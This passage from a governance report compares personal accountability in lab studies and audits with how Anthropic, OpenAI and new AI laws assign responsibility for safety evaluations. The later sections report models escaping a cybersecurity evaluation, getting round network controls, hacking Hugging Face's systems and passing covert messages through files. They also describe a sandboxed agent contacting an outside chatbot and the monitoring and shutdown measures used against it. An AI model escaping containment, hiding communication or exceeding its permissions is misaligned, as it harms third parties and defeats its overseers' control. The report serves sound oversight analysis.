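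American partners may also have had less room to improve because they already faced PCAOB inspections, personal sanctions and investors' lawsuits. Cunningham and colleagues point out that Britain does not allow class actions, so British auditors had less reason to fear lawsuits and a signature might have added more pressure.

The available data are not enough to separate these explanations, and the Dutch result is a reason not to rely too much on the signature, since Dutch partners had to sign too. The British result also calls for caution because the rule took effect soon after the financial crisis, when companies' estimates of their losses were changing quickly. Comparing British companies with foreign ones removes this problem only if both were recovering in much the same way. It seems safer to conclude that a signature can improve audits than to expect an effect as large as Britain's.

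### Senior managers in British banks

Britain went further with its banks after the financial crisis, when regulators found it hard to hold executives responsible because so many decisions had gone through committees. Since March 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required each senior manager at a bank to have a written statement of their responsibilities, and regulators must approve their appointment. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine the manager, but they have to show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

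The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which helps to run the regime, published its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* in December 2020. About 95 percent of the firms it surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is weak evidence because the firms were answering their own supervisor, the survey recorded opinions rather than whether banks made fewer serious mistakes, and there was no comparison group of similar banks outside the regime.

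Under the regime, the authority fined Carlos Abarca £81,620 in 2023. He was chief information officer of TSB in 2018, when the bank moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which left many of them unable to use their accounts properly. The authority found that he had not done enough to make sure that TSB's main supplier was ready to run the system, although the supplier had assured TSB that it was. A study director who accepts a distant laboratory's results without checking them makes a similar mistake, but the FDA has no power to fine her for it.

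In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed to halve the regime's administrative burden. Their plans included requiring advance approval for fewer roles and taking the rules on certifying less senior staff out of legislation, but senior managers would remain personally responsible. They objected mostly to paperwork and slow approvals, so the reform is not evidence that naming people had failed.

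### When a name seems to help

A name is more likely to change behaviour if somebody uses it. After Britain required audit partners to sign their reports, more financial analysts followed British companies and their forecasts became more accurate, compared with companies in countries where partners already signed, according to *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts’ Information* (2017). In the United States, early research cited by Cunningham and colleagues found no significant trading when firms filed Form AP, even if the partner had changed. But in an experiment they also cite, investors were less willing to invest in a company if its audit partner had another client that had to correct its accounts. Investors may therefore care about a partner's record without looking it up. A study director's main reader is the regulator, who can ask to see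 the raw data but visits only some laboratories.

The evidence that personal consequences matter is suggestive at best. In the American study, abnormal accruals fell for companies with a higher risk of lawsuits or serious weaknesses in their financial controls, where a bad audit could harm a partner more. But these were a few significant results among dozens of comparisons, and other measures of quality did not improve with them.

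Too much personal risk could also make the work worse. The accounting firm PwC warned in 2009 that partners who feared liability would avoid difficult judgements and order unnecessary checks. A study director with the same fear might describe every harmless change in a rat's liver as a possible effect of the test substance. The British test of reasonable steps is a better model than a penalty for being wrong, because it depends on whether the person checked what they signed for.

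None of the audit studies tested whether the named person needs real authority, since engagement partners already run their audits. The case for requiring that authority rests on examples like BTS Research, where one director worked mostly from a distance and a technician did not tell the study director about a failed test. A heavier penalty probably would not have helped if the director did not know about the problem. He needed staff who would tell him, and the power to stop the work until they had fixed the machine.

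Naming one person can also weaken the checks on them. *What's in a Name?*, a theoretical paper on reputation and monitoring that shares its main title with the American study, argues that partners who share a firm's reputation have a reason to watch one another. Once the public can blame a single partner, the others have less to lose and may watch less closely. The paper considers remedies such as better incentives inside the firm and monitoring by regulators. GLP fits this approach by having QA and inspectors check the study director's work, though the missing audits at Jiangsu Kerbio show that the people doing the checks need checking too.

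## Who answers for safety evaluations inside AI companies?

Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly explained how they decide whether a model is safe enough to release, but they have said much less about who answers for the individual tests behind that decision.

Somebody at Anthropic chose the cut-off for the virology tasks, ran them and accepted the scores. An evaluation owner would answer for all of that, as a study director does for a study. A release approver uses those scores and much other evidence to decide whether the company may release the model. Anthropic also has an officer who answers for its whole safety framework, and OpenAI has a committee that studies the results and recommends what to do.

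### How Anthropic approves a Risk Report

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models, plus some that only staff use, such as any model that does large-scale research entirely on its own. It sets out the threats Anthropic considered, the results of its capability and alignment evaluations, the protections in place, and whether the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

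Specialists inside the company assess the risks and write a draft report. Colleagues then check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member who answers for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board.

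Sending the comments to the board is a sensible safeguard. If a biologist at the company thinks the virology cut-off was too high, the board can read the objection even if both approvers rejected it. In a GLP study, by contrast, a regulator may never learn that QA and the study director disagreed.

The board and the trust normally hear about the decision only after it has been made. But they must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. For example, if Anthropic concluded that a new model could replace the experts needed to design a new pathogen, but that a rival's model could already do the same, the chief executive and the RSO could not rely on that argument to go ahead without approval from the board and the trust.

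The procedure does not make any one specialist responsible for a particular evaluation. Anthropic does not promise to name the people who draft the report. It may remove material from the public version to protect individuals' privacy, so outsiders might not see a name even if the internal version includes one. A reader of the virology scores can't tell whether one person was in charge of the tasks or six people each did a part.

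### Models released between reports

Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of any new public model that is significantly more capable than all the models whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research, Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days of recognising this.

Anthropic sets out steps for drafting, commenting on and approving Risk Reports, but not these separate analyses. The RSO must still approve the relevant deployment decisions, and so would have approved the release of Mythos 5.1. But the policy does not require anyone to accept the finding that the model does not reach CB-2, the threshold for new types of weapon. In practice, the RSO may well have done both.

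If Anthropic makes any decision to use a risky internal model between Risk Reports, it must explain in the next report how it made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable given what the company has learned since. This at least gives staff an incentive to record their reasons at the time, because a colleague will have to reconstruct them months later.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer

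In October 2024, Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's announcement of that year's revision. He succeeded Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. Of the people Anthropic has publicly named, the RSO has the responsibility most like a study director's, but he answers for a policy that covers every model rather than for a particular test.

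His duties also cut across jobs that GLP keeps apart. Under the Anthropic policy, the RSO:

- proposes changes to the policy and decides how to interpret it;
- approves decisions to develop or deploy a model;
- checks major contracts against the policy;
- oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources;
- receives and deals with reports that the company may have broken it.

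In a GLP laboratory, management would supply the resources and QA would look for breaches. Combining these roles in Anthropic's RSO could be awkward, because if a tester thought that the company had released a model without a required evaluation, the complaint might go to the person who had approved the release. Anthropic has planned for this by letting staff report to at least one executive who does not work under the RSO, and by sending complaints about the RSO's own conduct to at least one board member. Staff can report anonymously, and the board gets an update on these reports every quarter. Since February, employees have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a violation, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026).

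The chief executive and the RSO must both approve Risk Reports, and the policy doesn't say what happens if they disagree. Presumably either can refuse. But an RSO who did so would probably be refusing his own boss, and Anthropic doesn't say who can remove him from the post.

The FDA and the EPA would not accept two directors for one study, partly because staff might receive conflicting instructions. That objection is weaker for AI safety evaluations, because two people can share a yes-or-no decision about a finished report more easily than they can jointly run an animal room. But questioning them afterwards would still be a problem, because each could say they relied on the other.

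### From one model's tests to a report on everything

Anthropic's earlier system tied the report more closely to the tests. The 2024 policy, which a reader quotes in the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, required a Capability Report after a comprehensive assessment of a model. The report contained the findings, an argument that the model was far enough below the relevant threshold, and a recommendation about deployment. It went to the chief executive and the RSO. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, kept the post of RSO. The version that introduced Risk Reports came into force in February 2026.

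The same two approvers now approve something much larger. A Capability Report was roughly the size of a GLP final report, and one scientist could have known enough to sign it. A Risk Report covers many models, several kinds of threat, the company's security and the benefits of its products. It is a better basis for deciding whether Anthropic should go ahead, because a dangerous capability matters less if good protections surround it. But it covers too much for anyone who signs it to know each test well.

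Anthropic also no longer specifies in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It says the field is moving too fast for that, and its plan to retire the DNA test lends some support to this claim. Still, a study director signs a plan before the first dose, and anyone can later compare the report with the plan. If a developer can decide which tests count after seeing the results, readers depend more on the judgement of whoever decides.

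When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it determined that the model did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Partly for this reason, it published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

### Anthropic's own list of departures

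A rare look at how the company handles mistakes comes from October 2024, when Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four places where it had fallen short:

| What happened | What Anthropic said about it |
|---|---|
| It finished a round of evaluations three days late. | The delay let staff get better results from the model. |
| It replaced the tasks that the policy specified for testing a model's autonomy. | The policy was ambiguous on whether this needed a formal change, and the new tasks were better. |
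| Some evaluations left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. | The risk of seriously underestimating the model was low. |
| One set of evaluations was not designed to show a safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale. | It could not yet predict such margins with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. |

A study director would recognize these. The late round is a minor deviation, like weighing the rats a day late. Replacing the autonomy tasks is an intended change, which would need an amendment under GLP.

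The missing techniques are the most serious of the four because leaving them out makes the model look safer. One of them is to let the model try several times and count its best attempt. Without this, a model that can do a dangerous task on one try in ten may look incapable. The Capability Report had disclosed this gap inside the company, so somebody had noticed it before the review.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, which no regulator required it to compile. It concluded that all four items posed minimal risk and that it needed a better process for tracking whether it followed the policy. But it presented these conclusions as a company, so an outsider can't tell whether the same person left out the techniques and judged that omitting them posed minimal risk.

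### Who checks the approvers

The present policy lets more people check the work. Anthropic shares the complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. Employees who know the virology tasks can compare the report with what they saw. The company has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

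Review by 200 readers may catch errors that one busy signatory would miss. But as on a committee, each reader can assume that a colleague closer to the work has checked it, and none of them has to sign.

About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed the main procedures in the policy. Like QA, the firm checks procedure and doesn't assess the substance. But QA inspects every final report before it goes out, while the firm might not find a missing approval until many months after the release. Outside experts review the content of some Risk Reports. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request such a review and has had to approve the reviewers.

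AI models now do some of the evaluating, as in Anthropic's behavioural audit. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic says that AI systems may at some point do much of the research and analysis behind a risk assessment, and may be able to manipulate the evidence. It recommends very high standards of proof in that case. A human who signs for such an assessment would be vouching for work by systems similar to the one under test. Unlike a pathologist in an animal study, those systems might have a stake in the result.

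### OpenAI's committee and its leadership

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company oversees the framework and recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

The Safety Advisory Group can influence decisions but doesn't make the final one, a little like QA. Unlike QA auditors, its members are company leaders, and some may run the teams whose models or safeguards they are judging. This probably makes their recommendations better informed but less independent.

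The board's committee has more formal power. When OpenAI reorganised it in September 2024, it gave the committee authority, with the full board, to delay a release until the committee was satisfied about safety. The reporter Jay Peters listed its members then as Zico Kolter (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Anyone can hold these named people to account, but they are far from the testing, and the company's leadership briefs them on the evaluations. If a tester ran the wrong version of a model, the committee would find out only if someone lower in the company noticed and the news reached the committee.

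On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. It gives more detail on how the company gets from scores to a conclusion. Before testing, OpenAI sets levels of performance that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. A low score can help rule the threshold out. If the score is high, staff gather more evidence, for example from experts who try to get dangerous help from the model, because a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached the threshold. The company then makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

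If OpenAI decides that the remaining risk is acceptable, it documents its justification, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and, where available, on outside experts. It includes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. For example, OpenAI might justify a release by saying that the model can't carry out a long cyberattack, but that might change if somebody gave the model better tools. For a similar reason, OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

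This justification is OpenAI's closest equivalent to the conclusion of a GLP final report, because it connects the test results to a claim about safety. It would be useful to know who writes it, because that person could be asked six months later whether the conditions still held. In describing this step, OpenAI writes only that "we" document the justification and that a model "may be approved".

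OpenAI does name the entities legally responsible for compliance. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, these are OpenAI Ireland Limited in the European Union and OpenAI OpCo LLC in California. Officers including the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel can propose changes to the framework. A regulator therefore knows which company to contact, but not necessarily who could explain a cybersecurity score.

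### A test that caused harm itself

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into part of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives a detailed account in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Agents that should have been unable to communicate left each other messages by writing files to an internal service that supplied software packages. The models reached the internet through the same service, which became unstable and stopped working on 4 July. OpenAI began to treat the matter as a security incident the next day.

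Here the evaluation itself caused the damage, before any question of release arose. Whoever answers for such a test has to answer for its containment as well as its accuracy, which is difficult if the testers depend on systems that other people run. A cybersecurity specialist could design an excellent test without knowing that a package service offered a way out, much as the study director at BTS Research did not know about the failed clotting machine. To prevent the breakout, an evaluation owner would have needed the power to delay the test until someone had checked the network.

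OpenAI investigated with the security company CrowdStrike. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published independent reports. This is a more thorough inquiry than most laboratory errors receive, but it still took place at the level of the company. OpenAI has since tightened its rules for training, testing and release.

### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, which OpenAI denies. A spokesperson said the company has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, who all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (The Next Web, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

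The Financial Times had also described senior staff in existing teams taking over separate subjects, so the two accounts disagree mostly over whether that counts as disbanding the team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic in February to run the team, now works on the implications of self-improving AI.

The Next Web objected that no single team now has a complete view. It wrote that under the old structure a named team "owned" the decision that a model had reached a critical threshold, and that people could point to that team afterwards. This somewhat overstates the team's authority, because the Safety Advisory Group made recommendations on safeguards, which the leadership approved or rejected. But the team did bring the assessments together, and the July breakout shows why that matters. The breakout took both hacking skill and a readiness to get round restrictions. A cybersecurity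 lead might report the skill and an alignment researcher the behaviour, and both reports could be accurate without either describing the danger of the two combined. Similarly, the director who calculated the blood levels in the preservative study did not know about the double dose.

The new arrangement also has reasonable arguments in its favor. A central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, and its members may not work closely with the engineers who build the model. A biologist who works with those engineers would hear sooner that a change in training had made last month's test useless.

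She might also find it harder to report a bad result if her own manager wanted the model released. GLP allows in-house directors too, but adds an inspector who has no link to the study. So for OpenAI's new structure, whether someone independent of the leads checks their work matters more than which team they belong to.

Jain's position could make responsibility clearer than before, because one person now oversees three sets of evaluations. OpenAI had not previously named her in this role. She does part of a study director's job if she reads the results closely and has to approve the conclusions, but she is closer to test facility management if she only manages the three leads. In its statement, OpenAI doesn't specify which of these she does or name the leads.

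Frequent staff changes make it harder to find the person responsible for an evaluation later. Scandinaro ran the team for about five months. Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety, left in July, when OpenAI moved safety work back into its research organisation. The company had already dissolved two earlier safety teams. The people in charge of an evaluation in the spring may have left or changed jobs by now. Staff also change at GLP laboratories, but their records must show who directed a study on any given day.

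### Who decided that Astra was critical?

In August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because the model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and feedback. It also put off its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power the work needs.

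OpenAI gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations. On 1 September, two days before it released Astra, it announced that "we now believe" the model met the threshold.

The delay is good evidence that OpenAI's process could still slow an important product after the reorganisation. It is weaker evidence of how the process normally works, because it came a few weeks after a serious incident, when everyone at the company had reason to be careful. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had not said who made the decision in August. The September announcement also came from the company as a whole.

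OpenAI declared Astra Critical, so it did not use the rewrite of its rules to keep the model below that threshold, though the timing may look suspicious. It was rewriting the rules just as Astra approached their highest level, whereas a GLP laboratory could not rewrite a test guideline just because a pesticide was about to fail it. The more lasting problem is that OpenAI sets the threshold, runs the test and approves the release, so an outsider who doubts the result has nobody in a separate role to ask.

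### Reviews between stages

On 18 November OpenAI described how it manages a model's risks from training to public release. The company divides a model's life into three stages, and a model can pass to the next only after a safety review of both the model and the safeguards around it. 日本時事新聞 sets out the stages and the tests involved:

| Stage | Where people use the model | Testing |
|---|---|---|
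| Research | In isolated systems | OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break the isolation. |
| Internal deployment | In staff's daily work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Before this stage, staff test alignment and how easily they can monitor the model. Some tests replay records of past coding work. |
| External deployment | By the public and other organisations | Before release, staff run more alignment and safety evaluations and publish a system card. Outsiders also test the most capable models. |

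OpenAI regards the move from research to internal use as a large change in risk, because the model can then affect the company's own systems. A review at that point is more useful than one just before public release, when staff would already have been using the model for weeks. It also gives alignment evaluations an early and definite purpose, because someone has to decide whether a model that tends to slip past security restrictions should get access to the source code.

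The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the board's committee, which now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, oversees them. The word "may" leaves it unclear who makes the final decision when the group doesn't examine it.

Stopping a model raises the same issue of authority. On 20 September, an agent in a training exercise found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work two and a half hours after that. It has since described a central system, the Control Room, that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but someone still has to give the order. In the preservative study, a technician could stop dosing and reach the study director by telephone within minutes, because everyone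 knew whose decision it was.

After the incident, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It also investigates failures of its safeguards even if they do no harm. Any employee can propose that the company make an incident public, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The group can therefore recommend a safeguard and later decide whether to disclose that it failed. The board's committee above the group reduces this conflict of interest, and the company must at least consider disclosure when an employee proposes it.

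### Safety cases

OpenAI has also begun to work towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company published guidelines on technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and investigating misaligned behaviour.

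OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour. This caution seems justified. Engineers can calculate the load on an aircraft wing, but nobody yet has a comparable way to predict whether a model will look for a way out of its isolated environment.

Even an imperfect safety case could make it easier to find out who answers for what. A system card can list fifty results without connecting them, but a safety case has to connect them in an argument, for instance that the model can't reach the internet, that staff would notice if it did, and that they could stop it in time. A reader can then ask who answers for each step and who answers for the whole argument. If different people write the parts and a committee accepts the document, however, it could still be unclear who answers for the whole.

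### What outsiders can find out

The table puts the same six questions to both companies:

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who plans an evaluation? | Internal specialists | Probably the leads for each subject |
| Who runs it? | Staff, with some outside testers | Staff, with some outside testers |
| Who writes up the result? | Internal specialists draft the Risk Report | Staff, in the company's name |
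| Who approves the write-up? | The chief executive and the RSO approve the Risk Report | The Safety Advisory Group advises on what the results require |
| Who decides on release? | The chief executive and the RSO, sometimes with the board and the trust | The leadership, while the board's committee can delay a release |
| Whose name is public? | The RSO's and the chief executive's | The head of safety's and the board committee members' |

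In both columns, names are easier to find for steps closer to release than for the tests themselves. This is the reverse of GLP, where the study director's name is on the report of the rat study and an agency decides on the product.

Published policies can't show how a company assigns work internally. Anthropic may well have a list naming one person for each virology task, and OpenAI's cybersecurity lead may sign every result before it reaches the Safety Advisory Group. Somebody must at least know how each test works, or nobody could run it again on the next model. Such private assignments could provide much of what the FDA wanted from a study director inside the laboratory, such as one source of instructions and one person who hears about problems. They would be less useful to an outsider with a question about a score, who would have to ask the company and hope the question reached the right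 person.

Publishing the names of junior testers would carry risks, because their work concerns weapons and cyberattacks. A named virologist, for example, could attract unwelcome attention from people who want the dangerous details. A company could avoid this by giving the name to a regulator or an outside reviewer and publicly stating only that one person had signed.

METR, which also tests AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that accountability was common to them. Accountability here means plans for internal and external oversight that encourage a company to carry out its policy properly. Anthropic's RSO has this sort of responsibility, but a developer could meet it in full without putting anyone in charge of any individual evaluation. METR also stresses that each policy takes its own approach, so the arrangements at Anthropic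 and OpenAI are a poor guide to how Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft or Amazon divide the work.

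## Do AI laws and codes require a named person to sign?

The main AI safety laws in the European Union, California and New York put the legal duties on the company and do not require a named person to sign for an evaluation. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest, because it expects companies to make particular executives responsible for severe risks. But those executives answer for a kind of risk across the whole company, not for a single test such as Anthropic's virology tasks.

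### Europe gives risks to executives

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to do this. Companies can follow the Code or show compliance another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

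The Code's eighth commitment covers responsibility. A company can meet it by dividing the work roughly like this:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company handles systemic risk | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Managing the risks | Executives who run research or products, with managers under them |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
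| Giving the board assurance that it is adequate | A head of internal audit, for example, with outside auditors where appropriate |

The Code calls managing the risks "ownership", but owning a risk is very different from owning an evaluation. A head of research who owns the biological risk might pass the testing to a manager, who passes it to a team. An appendix requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the subject, but it doesn't require each test to have a leader.

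One clear strength of the Code's arrangement is that the executive who monitors the risks must not also run the research that creates them, much as a QA auditor under GLP must not work on the study he inspects. The Code is stricter here than at least one company has been, since Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both approves releases and receives complaints about them.

Developers who follow the Code also give the EU's AI Office a Model Report for each model. In it, the company explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, which foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion, and how it decided to go ahead. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official could read five of a model's answers about virology and see whether the graders had marked them too harshly. The AI Office thus sees more of the raw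 data than a reader of a system card does, but the report comes from the company, and no scientist has to sign it.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model or order its recall. Under the AI Act it can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information. The people who legally represent the company must supply the information, though its lawyers may do so for them. The company remains responsible if the answer is wrong. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is not yet clear how hard it will press a company about a single test.

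### California's ban on false statements

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results with each new frontier model.

The law forbids a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the ban does not cover a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

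The good-faith exemption is sensible, since an honest evaluator can underestimate a model, but it is hard to apply to a company. Suppose a company states in a system card that a model can't plan a cyberattack, although a tester had seen it do so twice. If the person who wrote the sentence had never heard about those two runs, it is unclear whether the company made the statement in good faith. In a GLP study, an inspector could ask the study director what she knew and what she did to find out. Under SB 53, the attorney general would have to work out whose knowledge counts.

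Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and only against a large developer. The maximum is $1 million per violation. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, and lawmakers added the good-faith exemption.

SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if those employees report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. An evaluator therefore has some legal protection when objecting to a misleading system card, but the company doesn't have to get the evaluator's agreement before publishing it.

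California's SB 1047 would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a yearly statement of compliance. The signatory would also have had to describe how they had checked compliance and which materials they had reviewed, a good requirement because it makes it harder to sign without looking. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and later signed the narrower SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

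### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the company's first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity, one below Critical. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards for such a model, in case it deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. The group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

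OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of this kind of autonomy. It had therefore relied on substitute tests, and it said "internal expert judgments, including from our Safety Advisory Group" had confirmed the result.

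The Midas Project doubted the substitutes because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. This is a good reason to ask how OpenAI chose the substitutes, though a model can lead a ranking and still fall short of a threshold. OpenAI's position on the wording is weaker, because it explained its reading in the safety report released with the model when it could have amended the framework beforehand. A study director who found an ambiguous instruction in her plan would sign an amendment to settle it, so others would know who chose that reading and why.

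The Midas Project accused OpenAI as a company, and OpenAI answered through a spokesperson who cited unnamed experts and a committee. SB 53 gave the Midas Project no way to find out who had decided that the substitute tests were good enough, and it didn't require OpenAI to have one person who could defend that decision.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding on the February complaint appears to have become public. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to rate each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk, including loss of control, but the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such ratings. OpenAI again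 said it complied, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

OpenAI may have assigned the ratings privately, but that would explain only part of the omission, because SB 53 requires developers to publish a summary of the assessments they carry out under their frameworks. A study director would have to account for a gap like this in her final report.

### California sues over the July breakout

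On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face. He wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Pho reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack. For some types of incident, lawmakers had limited what developers must report to cases that cause actual harm. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone, so a model under evaluation can break into another company's servers without meeting that definition.

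The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1-100", a placeholder for parties whom the state may identify later. The state could still add an individual, but it has not named one. A separate suit that month, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), also lists only organisations, including Anthropic, Google and Meta.

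Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with his office and published detailed technical reports. No court has yet tested the allegations. An investigator who had the name of the person in charge of each test would at least know whom to question about a particular incident.

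### New York dropped its responsible executive

New York's RAISE Act originally required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance and to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, contains neither requirement, according to a comparison by the law firm Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Most of the changes brought the Act closer to California's SB 53.

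Even the original version would not have created a study director, because its senior compliance officer would have answered for the company's whole safety protocol, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does for its policy. But the state could have questioned that officer, and dropping both the post and the audit removed two checks.

The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its ban on false statements and its good-faith exemption match California's. The penalties are a little higher, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), applies the ban to every frontier developer but the penalties only to large ones. It defines a developer as a "person" who trains a frontier model, and a person can be an individual or a company. The definition could cover a wealthy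 individual who trained a model alone, but it does not cover an employee who tests a company's model.

The Act does require some names. A large developer must register with the state's Department of Financial Services and give it three contacts to receive official inquiries. The department will leave the contacts' details out of its public list. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years. These disclosures don't have to identify who tested the developer's models.

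The same department already asks for personal signatures under its cybersecurity rule. A financial firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer sign a yearly notice of compliance, as Law360's *NY Banking Brief* describes. The notice covers the firm's whole security programme, so it is closer to the EPA's compliance statement than to a study report, but it shows that New York doesn't regard a personal signature as impractical.

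The RAISE Act lets the department write rules and consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The department could try to use this power to require the name of the person who accepted each evaluation result, although a developer might object that this goes beyond what lawmakers intended. The department opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act a week later.

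### Illinois brings back the audit

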